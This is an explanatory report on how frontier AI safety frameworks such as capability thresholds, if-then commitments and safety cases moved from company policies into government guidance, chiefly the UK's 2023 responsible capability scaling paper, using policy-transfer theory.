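# How frontier AI safety concepts entered government guidance in the UK, South Korea, Japan, Singapore and Canada

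## What are capability thresholds, if-then commitments and safety cases?

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Since September 2023, the companies that build such models have been publishing policies on how they will detect and manage severe risks from them, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Companies call these policies responsible scaling policies, preparedness frameworks or frontier AI frameworks. The term "frontier safety framework" covers them all.

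Over the same years, the governments of the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Singapore and Canada wrote their own documents on advanced AI. Their officials could borrow from the companies or from one another. Political scientists call such borrowing policy transfer, the use in one place of policies, ideas or wording from another. Three ideas recur in the companies' documents and the debate around them. A capability threshold is a stated ability that calls for new safeguards once a model has it. An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to have specific safeguards in place if a model reaches such a threshold, or else not to proceed. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

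### What a framework contains

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is the standard inventory of what these policies contain. It compares the policies of twelve developers and identifies nine elements. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept behind the policies in 2023.

| Element | What the developer undertakes | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
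|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | To name the abilities at which a model would pose severe risk | 9 |
| Model weight security | To protect the weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, from theft | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | To keep users from drawing on a model's dangerous abilities | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | To hold back release if the ability arrives before the safeguard | 9 |
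| Conditions for halting development | To stop building the model in the same case | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | To test hard enough not to underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | To test at stated points, such as during training and before release | 9 |
| Accountability | To set up oversight inside or outside the company | 12 |
| Updates | To revise the policy as knowledge improves | 12 |

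Every developer promises some protection at release, some oversight and some way of revising the policy. Fewer make promises that could force a company to give up a product. Only six frameworks (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) contain all nine elements. According to METR, the only three developers without capability thresholds are Naver of South Korea, Cohere of Canada and NVIDIA. So the South Korean and Canadian frameworks were a less complete template than the American ones. No Japanese or Singaporean company is on the list.

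Developers set different thresholds for the same danger. OpenAI considers whether a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what tools available in 2021 could provide. Microsoft rates this danger on a four-level scale from low to critical. Besides biological weapons, the most common threats in the frameworks are cyberattacks and AI systems that speed up AI research.

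A framework can contain an element and still commit its owner to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would score 54%. Much of the shortfall comes from wording. Developers write that they "may consider" a step as large as pausing development, and often leave unclear who decides. The scores measure written commitments, and what a company does may be better or worse. The criteria also come from industries that have had decades of accidents to learn from.

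### One commitment, from threat to decision

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on if-then commitments in 2023, explained them for outsiders in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in September 2024. He wrote his own example instead of copying a company's so that commercial and legal considerations would not complicate it.

The threat is that a model could serve as an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, and fewer still would want to use it for mass killing. A model that could guide a novice through the work would greatly increase the number of people both able and willing to use such weapons.

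Karnofsky calls the threshold a tripwire. He places it at the ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. In his notes, he suggests that the person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months but no deep expertise, and that a substantial chance might mean more than 10%.

Testing for these capabilities is difficult. The ideal experiment would give such people the model and some basic equipment, give a control group only the equipment, and compare how many in each group succeed. Nobody can run it, because success would mean a real weapon. Karnofsky suggests substitutes, such as laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, or having a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat channel to learn where advice helps most. The simplest option, and the usual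 one when he was writing, is a question-and-answer test in biology and chemistry. Because this is easier than the real task, a model that fails is probably well short of the tripwire, but a model that passes may or may not be near it. Testers also have to work at getting the best out of a model, because better prompts or tools can bring out abilities that a casual test misses. Developers can allow for such errors by acting when the threshold looks close, before a model has clearly crossed it.

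If a model has the tripwire ability, the developer may deploy it only where a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Both safeguards are needed, because users can talk a model out of its trained refusals, a practice known as jailbreaking, and anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals. Developers check the protection on a deployed model by red teaming, in which testers attack the system as an adversary would, and the protection passes only if those attacks fail.

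A developer that cannot put the safeguards in place commits not to deploy the model or even keep it. In practice, this means pausing development once warning signs appear. Karnofsky also allowed for an escape clause under which a developer might abandon the commitment if a rival that had made no such promise came close to building a more capable model.

If-then commitments are politically attractive because people who expect a dangerous ability next year can sign the same promise as people who think it will never appear. The sceptics would expect to pay for little more than testing. Karnofsky acknowledged that no test will fully rule out a dangerous ability, that voluntary promises are unlikely to hold against large commercial opportunities, and that the approach is poorly suited to harms that build up through many small incidents.

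### Capability, compute and use

Many of the harms that worry legislators are cumulative, such as software turning down thousands of good job applicants. Laws on AI therefore often use criteria other than a model's abilities to decide which rules apply. The European Union is not one of the five countries, but its AI Act and the accompanying code together use every kind of criterion.

A compute threshold is a cutoff based on the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer can work out a model's training computation in advance, and a regulator can check it without testing the model. But computation is only a proxy for ability, and the relation between the two changes as training methods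 improve.

A use-based risk tier is a class of duties that depends on what people use a system for. Under the AI Act, a system that employers use to filter job applications is high-risk, however capable its underlying model is.

This section takes its account of capability thresholds from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by METR. Signatories define tiers of risk by what a model can do, and at least one tier must describe capabilities the model does not yet have. A developer might reasonably set a threshold at the ability to help a novice build a weapon.

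Rules based on use, compute and capability often cover different systems. A small program that ranks job applicants triggers duties because of its use, though it is far below a compute threshold and has no capabilities related to pathogens. A very large unreleased model may cross the compute threshold before anyone has used it for hiring or found it dangerous.

### Safety cases

A capability threshold specifies when a developer must act, but not how much evidence of safety is enough. Safety cases address that second question. The practice developed in British regulation of hazardous industries, and it requires whoever runs a system to argue that it is safe. The operator states a claim, such as "releasing this model through our website will not significantly help anyone build a weapon", breaks it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence that critics can challenge. Stelling and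 colleagues list the usual arguments for frontier AI. A developer may argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that controls around the model would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harmful actions. A safety case applies only to the use and setting it names. If the developer later publishes the weights, an argument that relied on filters around its website no longer holds, and the developer must make a new one.

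Frameworks have moved towards this way of reasoning. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and began requiring its staff to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Safety-case methods partly inspired this approach.

### How the template spread, and how it changed

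Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. Between the first and last of these, the UK government adopted the idea of managing risk by thresholds, which it called responsible capability scaling. Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with encouraging the other two companies. That may be so, but Karnofsky was privately urging companies to adopt such commitments in the same period, so the three also had a common prompt. Their first versions differed on the central question of how to match safeguards to capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI tied particular safeguards to particular capability levels, whereas Google DeepMind left the match to be decided case by case.

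By December 2025, twelve developers had published a framework, by METR's count. Twenty companies had by then signed the commitments made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, which included a promise to write one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories that had published no such framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

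The twelve include Anthropic's 2025 policy, in which the company promised to pause if the required safeguards were not ready. Anthropic dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. It explained that its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had also given ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they end. Anthropic added that some safeguards for later levels seemed beyond any single company, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. In the new policy, it also argues that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

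Since the rewrite, Anthropic has kept one list of what it plans to do whatever its rivals do and another of what it recommends for the whole industry. It still commits to delaying a model if it has clear evidence that it is ahead of every competitor with a highly capable model, or if all competitors at that level have strong safety measures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, confirms the loss of the pause commitment but adds that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. Defenders of the change can also point out, as the personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* does, that earlier versions reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The duty to stop used to depend on the model and its safeguards, but it now also depends on competitors' progress and safety measures.

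One threshold in the new version of the policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research so much that progress doubles, so that one year brings what two years would have brought before. In the policy's example, a normal year combines three times the computation with a threefold gain in efficiency, for a ninefold advance. Two such years multiply to 81-fold, so doubled progress means an 81-fold advance in a single year. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared in a filing for investors that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met it.

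On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports Amodei's statement that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company was acting early to meet a higher standard. By that account, the company used the discretion that its policy has expressly reserved since April 2026. Because Anthropic's framework has changed, a government that copied it in late 2026 would have adopted a different version from one that copied it in 2023.

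### Guidance, code, decree, statute

Governments can adopt any of these ideas with more or less legal force. Guidance is official advice, with no penalty for ignoring it. A code sets out practices more formally, often for companies to sign. Lawyers class guidance, and codes that carry no penalty, as soft law. Some codes are backed by a law. For example, a developer can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that it complies with the AI Act.

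A decree is a binding rule that the executive issues under powers granted by a statute. The executive can amend it without a new vote in the legislature, which suits figures that go out of date quickly, so South Korea's AI law leaves its compute threshold to a decree. The legislature passes statutes, which can create offences and fines. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

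Binding rules are not always stricter than voluntary ones. SB 53 is a statute, but it lets each developer choose the thresholds it will be held to, while guidance may name an exact threshold that no one has to follow. In a 2024 sketch for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky expected legal force to come late. Companies would first experiment, with non-binding advice from AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced AI and publish methods (the UK's has been called the AI Security Institute since 2025). Formal standards and outside audits would come next. He thought regulation built on commitments that had proved practical could follow around autumn 2026 at the earliest, about two years after he wrote.

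## How can one tell copying from adaptation?

When two governments publish similar rules on AI, one may have taken them from the other, or both may have been reacting to the same problem. Political scientists have studied the spread of policies since the 1960s and have struggled to tell these two cases apart for most of that time. Wolman (2009), in *Policy Transfer*, counts a policy as transferred only if the adopting government knew at least something about its use elsewhere. Governments that arrive at similar rules without knowing of each other's have converged. On that definition, comparing two finished texts cannot show whether a policy was transferred, because the answer depends on what the officials knew when they wrote.

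### Who took what, from whom, and how closely

Many studies start from the definition in *Learning from abroad* (Dolowitz and Marsh, 2000), which describes policy transfer as a process in which knowledge of policies, administrative arrangements, institutions and ideas in one political setting is used to develop their counterparts in another. Dolowitz and Marsh mainly ask who takes part, what they transfer, from where, and to what degree. They also ask why governments borrow and whether the results succeed, but those questions only arise if borrowing took place.

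For official documents on AI, the "who" can include civil servants, staff of AI safety institutes, and outside experts who advise both companies and ministries. The "what" can be a goal, a regulatory tool, an institution or just a concept, and a government can adopt one without the others. Stone (2012), in *Transfer and translation of policy*, points out that governments can converge on a broad objective and still choose quite different instruments. For example, two governments might both want to keep AI from helping terrorists make a pathogen, but one might hold back dangerous models while the other screens the firms that sell synthetic DNA.

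The "from where" question has to be broadened to include companies, because Wolman's definition covers only transfer between units of government and frontier safety frameworks come from companies. Stone criticises this focus on states for playing down think tanks, consultancies, law firms and other outsiders that spread policies, and it is reasonable to add AI developers to that list. But a company's framework is a set of promises about its own conduct, which a government cannot make on its behalf. The government can only turn "we will not deploy" into "developers should not deploy" or "developers must not deploy", so even the closest official copy changes who is speaking and who is bound.

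Dolowitz and Marsh distinguish four degrees of transfer. In copying, a government takes over a policy directly and completely, as a ministry would if it reprinted a company's threshold for biological weapons as guidance. In emulation, it takes the idea behind the policy and writes its own details, as the ministry would if it kept the idea of a threshold but set its own, with its own tests. A combination mixes parts of policies from several places, which the ministry would be doing if it attached the company's threshold to an existing licensing scheme for chemicals. In inspiration, the loosest degree, a policy elsewhere prompts officials to act, but what they write does not draw on it. A minister who read the company's framework and responded with a research fund would at most have been inspired.

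In ordinary speech, "adaptation" means emulation or combination. Where a government got an idea is a separate question from how closely it followed the source. For example, a government could copy word for word a neighbour's decree that was itself a loose adaptation of a company's policy.

Adaptation can be a sign that a government borrowed carefully. Rose (1991), in *What is Lesson-Drawing?*, asked under what circumstances, and to what extent, a programme that works in one place can transfer to another. According to Wolman, Rose expected a programme to transfer poorly if it depended heavily on institutions that the borrower lacks. Frontier frameworks have this weakness because they assume that whoever applies them can test an unreleased model and order work on it to stop. A company's management can do both, but a ministry can do neither unless a law or an agreement gives it access. A government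 that drew its lessons carefully would rewrite those parts of a framework first.

Rose's approach also fits frontier AI less well because it presupposes a programme that is known to work, and in 2023 no framework had a record of preventing anything. Critics also doubt that officials reason this way. The review article *Transferência e aprendizagem* cites cases of governments following one another into poor policies, and notes that a politician may borrow a model merely to appear to be doing something. *Politics, Power and Policy transfer* criticises Dolowitz and Marsh, too, for imagining a logical series of steps with a beginning and an end. These objections weaken the theory as an explanation of why officials acted more than they weaken its vocabulary for describing what officials produced.

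### Ideas that change as they move

A more radical criticism is that policies always change as they travel. Freeman (2009), in *What is 'translation'?*, treats research, policy and practice as acts of translation, and Stone quotes his rejection of a model in which a message passes in a straight line from A to B. She also quotes Lendvai and Stubbs, who say "disturbances" occur between a policy's creation, transmission and reception. On this view, officials who read about capability thresholds interpret them in terms of the risks and legal forms they know. An official used to product safety may read "threshold" as a pass mark for a finished product, although it was meant as a warning line for a model still in training.

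*Transferência e aprendizagem* argues that translation describes some transfers well and others badly, because the result is occasionally a copy. Copying can therefore still be distinguished from adaptation, which would be difficult if every transfer were a translation. Stone considers straightforward copying of legislation unusual, so the sensible starting assumption is that a government has adapted, and a claim that it copied needs stronger evidence.

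Stone observes that a transferred policy keeps changing after adoption in response to local conditions, so a judgement about whether it was copied or adapted holds only for the version at a particular date. In AI the original policy changes too. A ministry that had copied Anthropic's old promise to pause would now have a stricter rule on paper than the company.

Governments also adopt words more easily than the duties behind them. Wolman cites Mossberger's research on enterprise zones, areas where governments offer businesses special terms to encourage investment. The attractive label spread further than any particular design and came to cover a very wide range of local development programmes. "Red teaming" and "safety case" could easily become similarly broad labels. A regulator can also require everything a safety case contains under an older name. Any test therefore has to examine duties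 as well as vocabulary.

### Five questions for an official text

A reader can put the same five questions to a statute, a decree, a code or a piece of guidance:

1. What triggers a duty: what a model can do, how much computation its training used, what people use it for, or nothing at all?
2. What must follow once something has triggered the duty, and is stopping among the options?
3. Who sets the line, and who judges whether a model or system has crossed it?
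4. Does the text call for a structured safety argument?
5. Does the text cite or closely follow a developer's framework or another government's document?

Questions 1 to 4 compare the content of the official text with the developers' template. The template's most distinctive feature is a trigger based on capability. Soft law will commonly have no trigger, since the same advice often applies to every developer at all times.

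Developers differ on the part of question 2 about stopping, so a government that left out a halt might still be following some company's framework closely. Under question 3, frameworks usually have the developer do both jobs, so a text that gives either to a public body has changed the template in an important way. The change may exist only on paper. Stone notes that countries hoping to join the European Union passed laws modelled on EU standards even when the state lacked the capacity to carry them out. A ministry with the power to judge a model but no staff able to test one would be in a similar position.

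Question 4 is about whether the guidance contains the substance of a safety case, whatever name it uses. Question 5 is the only one about origins, and it is the hardest to answer from the text alone.

An invented example shows how the questions work. Suppose a company's framework contains this passage:

> If testing shows that a model can give a novice substantial help in producing a biological weapon, we will not deploy it until red-teamers have tried and failed to obtain that help. If we cannot build adequate safeguards, we will pause the model's development.

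An invented Ministry A publishes this clause as guidance:

> If testing shows that a model can substantially help a novice produce a biological weapon, the developer should not deploy it until red-teamers have tried and failed to get that help. A developer that cannot build adequate safeguards should pause the model's development.

An invented Ministry B puts this clause into a decree:

> Before offering the public a laboratory-advice service built on a general-purpose model, the operator shall adversarially test the service and report to the Ministry whether it substantially helps an untrained person produce a biological weapon. The Ministry may suspend the service until the operator has remedied any defect.

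| Question | Ministry A | Ministry B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | Capability | Use: offering laboratory advice to the public |
| 2. What follows | Safeguards that withstand red teaming, or else no release and a pause in development | Testing and a report, with possible suspension of the service |
| 3. Who sets the line and who judges | The ministry adopts the company's line; the developer judges | The ministry decides what counts as a defect and whether there is one |
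| 4. Safety argument | None | None |
| 5. Closeness to a source | Nearly word for word | One shared phrase and the use of red teaming |

Ministry A copied the company's text. It softened "will" to "should" and changed the subject of the sentence, but it kept the structure, including its flaws. Neither text explains how much help is "substantial" or how skilled the red-teamers must be. Stone cites Sharman's warning that governments that hurriedly cut and paste from foreign models can copy the mistakes too.

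Ministry B has adapted the concept, keeping the danger and the testing method but fitting them into a scheme for supervising services. As a result, if a developer finds the dangerous ability in an unreleased model, Ministry A's guidance already applies, but Ministry B's decree does not apply until somebody builds a laboratory-advice service on that model.

The two clauses get the same answer to question 4, which shows how narrow the question is. Ministry A wants the attacks to fail, but a safety argument would also need a reason to treat their failure as good evidence, for instance that the attackers had as much skill and time as a real terrorist group would. If Ministry B had required the operator to "explain, with evidence, why the service will not help an untrained person make a weapon", the answer would have been closer to yes, even without the phrase "safety case".

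### When similar wording proves nothing

If Ministry A had instead published its guidance in March and the company its framework in June, the table would be the same, but the company would look like the borrower. Google DeepMind published its framework after the UK had adopted responsible capability scaling, so any similarity between the two could reflect influence in either direction. Companies that wrote frameworks after the Seoul summit in May 2024 were fulfilling commitments made there, and a developer subject to California's SB 53 has legal reasons to make its framework fit the statute.

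Both texts may also have drawn on a third source. METR and Karnofsky were promoting if-then commitments in 2023, so a ministry could have learned the idea from them without reading a company's policy. It could likewise have taken safety cases directly from British industrial regulation.

Similar policies can also come from parallel invention, in which many governments make the same choice independently. Braun and Gilardi (2006), in *Taking 'Galton's Problem' Seriously*, call this "spurious diffusion". Their example is the spread of an American style of law, which Kelemen and Sibbitt attribute to economic liberalisation and political fragmentation within each country. Stone gives freedom of information laws and the ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against public bodies, as classic examples of transfer. But two of the several explanations Bennett (1997) examined in *Understanding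 ripple effects* treat the spread of both as a by-product of modernisation, through the growth of the state or through democratisation.

Braun and Gilardi's model of policy choice makes clear why the finished text cannot reveal which of these happened. A government replaces its old policy with a new one when

*nU*₂ − *mU*₁ > *C*/*p*

Here *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the political rewards of the old and new policies, *m* and *n* are their effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 1, *C* is the cost of finding and introducing the new policy, and *p* is the chance that the reform goes through. In an invented example, both rewards are 1, the old policy's effectiveness is 0.3, the cost is 0.1 and the chance of success is 0.4, so the right-hand side is 0.25. A government that rates the new policy's effectiveness at 0.5 gets 0.2 on the left-hand side and keeps the old policy. If it sees the new policy succeed in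 a neighbouring country and raises its estimate to 0.6, it gets 0.3 and switches. Another government, whose own experts had already put the figure at 0.6, also switches. Both governments adopt the same policy by the same calculation, but only the first has learned from a neighbour.

Galton's problem is that countries which influence one another are not independent observations. If five governments all recommend testing before release, each may have decided separately that testing is wise, or one may have decided this and the other four repeated it.

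Shared details are stronger evidence of copying when they are arbitrary. Braun and Gilardi note that parallel invention assumes a problem with an inherent rational solution, because otherwise independent governments would be unlikely to reach the same answer. Testing a model before release is such an obvious step that finding it in two documents is very weak evidence of copying. An unusual list of exceptions or a shared drafting flaw is much harder to explain as coincidence. Compute thresholds fall in between. There is no natural boundary at 10²⁵ FLOP, but legislators like round powers of ten and only a few are plausible, so an exact match suggests borrowing without proving it or identifying the source.

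Firmer evidence has to come from outside the wording. A citation shows that officials knew of a document, which satisfies Wolman's condition, but they may have added it for respectability after settling the policy. Dates can rule out a direction of influence, though publication dates can mislead if the parties had exchanged drafts or talked beforehand. Successive drafts are more informative. If the draft that followed a company's comments is the first to include a capability threshold, and uses the company's words, the case for transfer is strong. Consultation records, which include submissions from companies and others and the government's replies, can show who suggested a phrase and why officials accepted it.

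Those records matter just as much where a government has no thresholds. Officials may never have considered thresholds, or they may have rejected them after studying the companies' frameworks. Dolowitz and Marsh count the second case, a negative lesson, as a form of transfer, but the published rule would not show it.

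## How did company scaling policies become UK government guidance in 2023?

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the UK's Technology Secretary, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. The UK was preparing to host the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, the first major international meeting on the risks of the most capable models. Formal talks with other countries and with companies had opened on 4 September. One of the government's five aims for the summit was to identify the measures that individual developers should take.

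On 19 September, Donelan updated MPs on the preparations in *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (UK Parliament, 2023). Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy the same day, and both documents mention Paul Christiano, a researcher at the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC). Donelan welcomed him as an adviser to the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government's new team for evaluating powerful models. Anthropic wrote that it had designed its policy in the spirit of a framework that Christiano and ARC Evals, the centre's testing group (later METR), were developing.

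### The companies' replies

Donelan's request covered nine areas of safety. Anthropic answered in a letter dated 5 October, which it later published as *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (Anthropic, 2023). On 27 October the government announced that the companies had published their policies. Its press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (UK government, 2023), names Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. A companion government page adds Inflection.

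In the press release, officials described responsible capability scaling as something several companies were already doing, though the evidence suggests that one company had set out the practice in full and others had begun or promised it. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies*, which scores the replies against the government's recommendations, gives Anthropic 82% and Amazon 58%, and credits only Anthropic with a published scaling policy. According to Futurum Group's *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, Microsoft reported that it and OpenAI had jointly defined capability thresholds. Those thresholds triggered a review before release, whereas Anthropic had tied its own to particular safeguards. OpenAI was still planning its policy, and said in *Frontier risk and preparedness* that a new team would write it.

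### A menu of nine processes

The government published its own paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (UK government, 2023), on the same day as the replies. It has a chapter on each of the nine areas, and responsible capability scaling comes first. Six more chapters build on promises that leading companies had made at the White House in July:

- testing models and red teaming them
- sharing information about models with governments and others
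- protecting model weights and other sensitive systems
- giving outsiders a way to report vulnerabilities
- marking AI-generated material
- researching the risks of AI

Officials added a chapter on preventing and monitoring misuse and another on controlling and auditing training data. In Dolowitz and Marsh's terms, the paper as a whole is a "combination".

The government gave the paper very little force. It called the paper a "potential menu" for a very small number of organisations at the cutting edge, said it was neither suggesting nor mandating any particular combination of practices, and left companies to decide which ones applied to them. It also warned that some might be infeasible or undesirable. Most of the practices are written as commands ("Prepare to pause training runs"), so anyone who skips the introduction will take them for firmer instructions than they are.

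The government limited capability scaling to frontier AI, arguing that safety measures must be proportionate and that capabilities are the key driver of risk, which is also the premise of the companies' frameworks.

### The chapter on responsible capability scaling

In this chapter, the government asks developers to decide in advance how much risk they will accept and what they will do when they reach that limit.

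A developer would first assess a model's risks, both before training it and before releasing it, because a dangerous model can do harm if someone steals or leaks it. The assessment would cover unlikely but severe harms and consider the model's benefits. A substantial change, such as giving the model access to new tools, could call for a new assessment.

The developer would then set "risk thresholds", assessment results that would trigger particular actions. The government gave the example of a developer that wants to avoid deploying a system that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud. It wanted thresholds specific enough for different observers with the same information to agree on whether a model had reached one. But it conceded that the science of testing was not advanced enough to produce a complete set of tests this precise, and suggested that developers also weigh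 expert forecasts and unexpected findings. A developer could set a lower threshold as a buffer, so that a model did not pass the main one unnoticed. It could also publish its thresholds and consult the government when setting them.

Developers would commit to specific safeguards for each threshold, to be applied if a model reached it. They would then assess the remaining risk, since the planned safeguards might not be enough. Officials offered a test used in British safety regulation, under which a developer might accept a risk only once it was "as low as reasonably practicable". Safeguards would also differ between continued training, internal use, public access and the release of model weights, which nobody can reverse. The government advised developers to start with small or reversible releases.

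If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the developer should be prepared to pause training or to reduce access to a model already on the market. It might warn customers in advance that they could lose access. The developer would inform the government when a model reached a threshold, and again before deploying it. The board might sign off the scaling policy, and named individuals might be responsible for key decisions. Outsiders would verify that the company was following its policy, for example through independent audits.

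### Where the government and Anthropic differed

In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compared Anthropic's first policy with this chapter. Each researcher picked the recommendations they considered essential for a scaling policy to substantially reduce catastrophic risk, and the group kept those that at least half had picked. They concluded that Anthropic had made a commendable start but that its policy had several gaps. They gave no scores, so the findings rest on the judgement of a few people, and they did not examine internal accountability.

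Anthropic was much more specific about thresholds than the government's chapter, which contains no figures. It had defined a ladder of AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, and placed its own models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. A model met the self-replication threshold if it passed half of a set of tasks, with one success in ten attempts counting as a pass.

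Yet Anthropic's threshold for misuse falls short of the government's standard that observers should be able to agree on whether a threshold has been met. Anderson-Samways and colleagues point out that experts could easily differ over what counts as a significant increase in risk. They criticized Anthropic's tentative idea for level 4 more strongly. A model would reach that level when AI became the primary source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. They cite an estimate that the risk of a bioweapons disaster killing more than 1,000 people, without any help from AI, already exceeds 1% a year. On their reading, level 4 would not apply until AI had roughly doubled that risk. In other industries, the highest tolerated risk of an event on that scale ranges from one in 10,000 a year to one in ten billion, so 1% is a hundred times the most lenient limit.

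The UK's Health and Safety Executive set that lenient figure in 1991 and later made it ten times stricter. The government therefore had a domestic model for numerical limits, but in the paper it accepted qualitative criteria instead. Anderson-Samways and colleagues want a government or industry body to set standard thresholds eventually, which is more than the UK proposed.

The thresholds also measure different things. The government defined them by the risk that remains "given currently existing mitigations", while Anthropic defined level 3 by a model's underlying knowledge and abilities, ignoring its safety training, which a thief could remove. Suppose a model could give instructions for culturing a dangerous pathogen but reliably refuses to. Anthropic would place it at level 3 and require stronger security. On a literal reading of the UK paper, the same model might fall below the threshold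 because its refusals keep the risk low. The paper warns elsewhere that merely possessing some models may be dangerous, so officials may not have intended that result.

Anthropic was also more exact about testing and safeguards. It promised to test for the next level after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training computation adjusted for better methods, and at least every three months. Before it released a level 3 model, world-class experts would have to spend dozens of hours per topic trying and failing to get dangerous help from the model. The government's paper recommended testing at several checkpoints and referred developers to its other chapters for possible safeguards. The paper covered more kinds of harm, including fraud and bias, while Anthropic's policy dealt only with catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars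 in damage.

Anthropic committed to pausing, while the government only asked companies to prepare to pause. Anthropic also undertook to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The government went further on models already in use. It wanted developers to be ready to cut access, whereas Anthropic expected that it would rarely need to withdraw a model. Anthropic reserved the option of loosening its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, but the government's chapter has no such exception.

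The government asked for more openness to outsiders than Anthropic had promised. Anderson-Samways and colleagues found only one mention of talking to governments in Anthropic's policy, and it concerned that emergency. Anthropic also said it might work with law enforcement on serious misuse by customers, but it did not promise to tell any government when a model reached a threshold. The policy envisaged outside audits only in its sketch of level 4, although ARC had already tested one of Anthropic's models for autonomous abilities. The government wanted independent evaluators to examine models before release, with enough time and with access to versions without safeguards. Anderson-Samways and colleagues recommended bringing Anthropic's audits forward to level 3.

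The two were similar on internal accountability. Anthropic required its board to approve changes to the policy and a named officer to report on it every quarter.

### Who borrowed from whom?

UK officials were probably already working on the subject when Anthropic published its policy. The government's paper came out 38 days later, so they had time to draw on the policy, but they already had their own name for the idea by 5 October, when Anthropic's letter answered questions under the heading "Responsible Capability Scaling". If they had started from the policy, they would have had sixteen days to read it, rename its central idea and put a question about it to several companies. The press release says only that Donelan made the request "last month", so the request may even have come before the policy.

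Government proposals also influenced company policies. Anthropic wrote that its scaling policy drew on emerging proposals from governments in the UK, the EU and the US, as well as on ARC's work. Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the framework when it announced the policy, and hoped its own version would be useful to policymakers.

The government thanked ARC too, among the organisations that had commented on drafts or suggested practices, and it showed the paper to the companies before publication. The paper does not cite Anthropic's policy in its footnotes, but some of the wording is close. Both texts warn about "overshooting" a threshold and recommend a lower "buffer" to prevent this. The shared terms suggest a common source or direct borrowing, although a careful engineer might think of a safety margin independently. Officials could have found the terms in Anthropic's policy,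 heard them from ARC, or received them in a comment on the draft.

Most plausibly, ARC's idea reached both Anthropic and the government, and officials also knew Anthropic's version by the time they finished the guidance. This meets Wolman's condition that the borrower knew of the original. Officials kept the structure of thresholds and safeguards but wrote their own details, which is emulation.

*Update on the AI Safety Summit* (UK Parliament, 2023), a ministerial statement of 9 November, described the companies as publishing their policies in response to the government's paper. Some may have adjusted their replies after seeing a draft of the paper, but Anthropic had sent its reply three weeks before the paper came out.

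### What happened at Bletchley

Responsible capability scaling had critics before the summit opened. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, argued in *Figuring on Biggering* that such proposals could not be trusted to assess AI risk honestly. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, said most of the government's requests were fine but found independent risk assessments "glaringly missing". It judged none of the companies' policies close to adequate. The government's paper does recommend outside evaluators, but it leaves the overall assessment of risk to the developer.

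On 30 October, trade unions and non-profits criticised the AI Safety Summit's guest list in an open letter to the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, according to Allen & Overy's *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do*.

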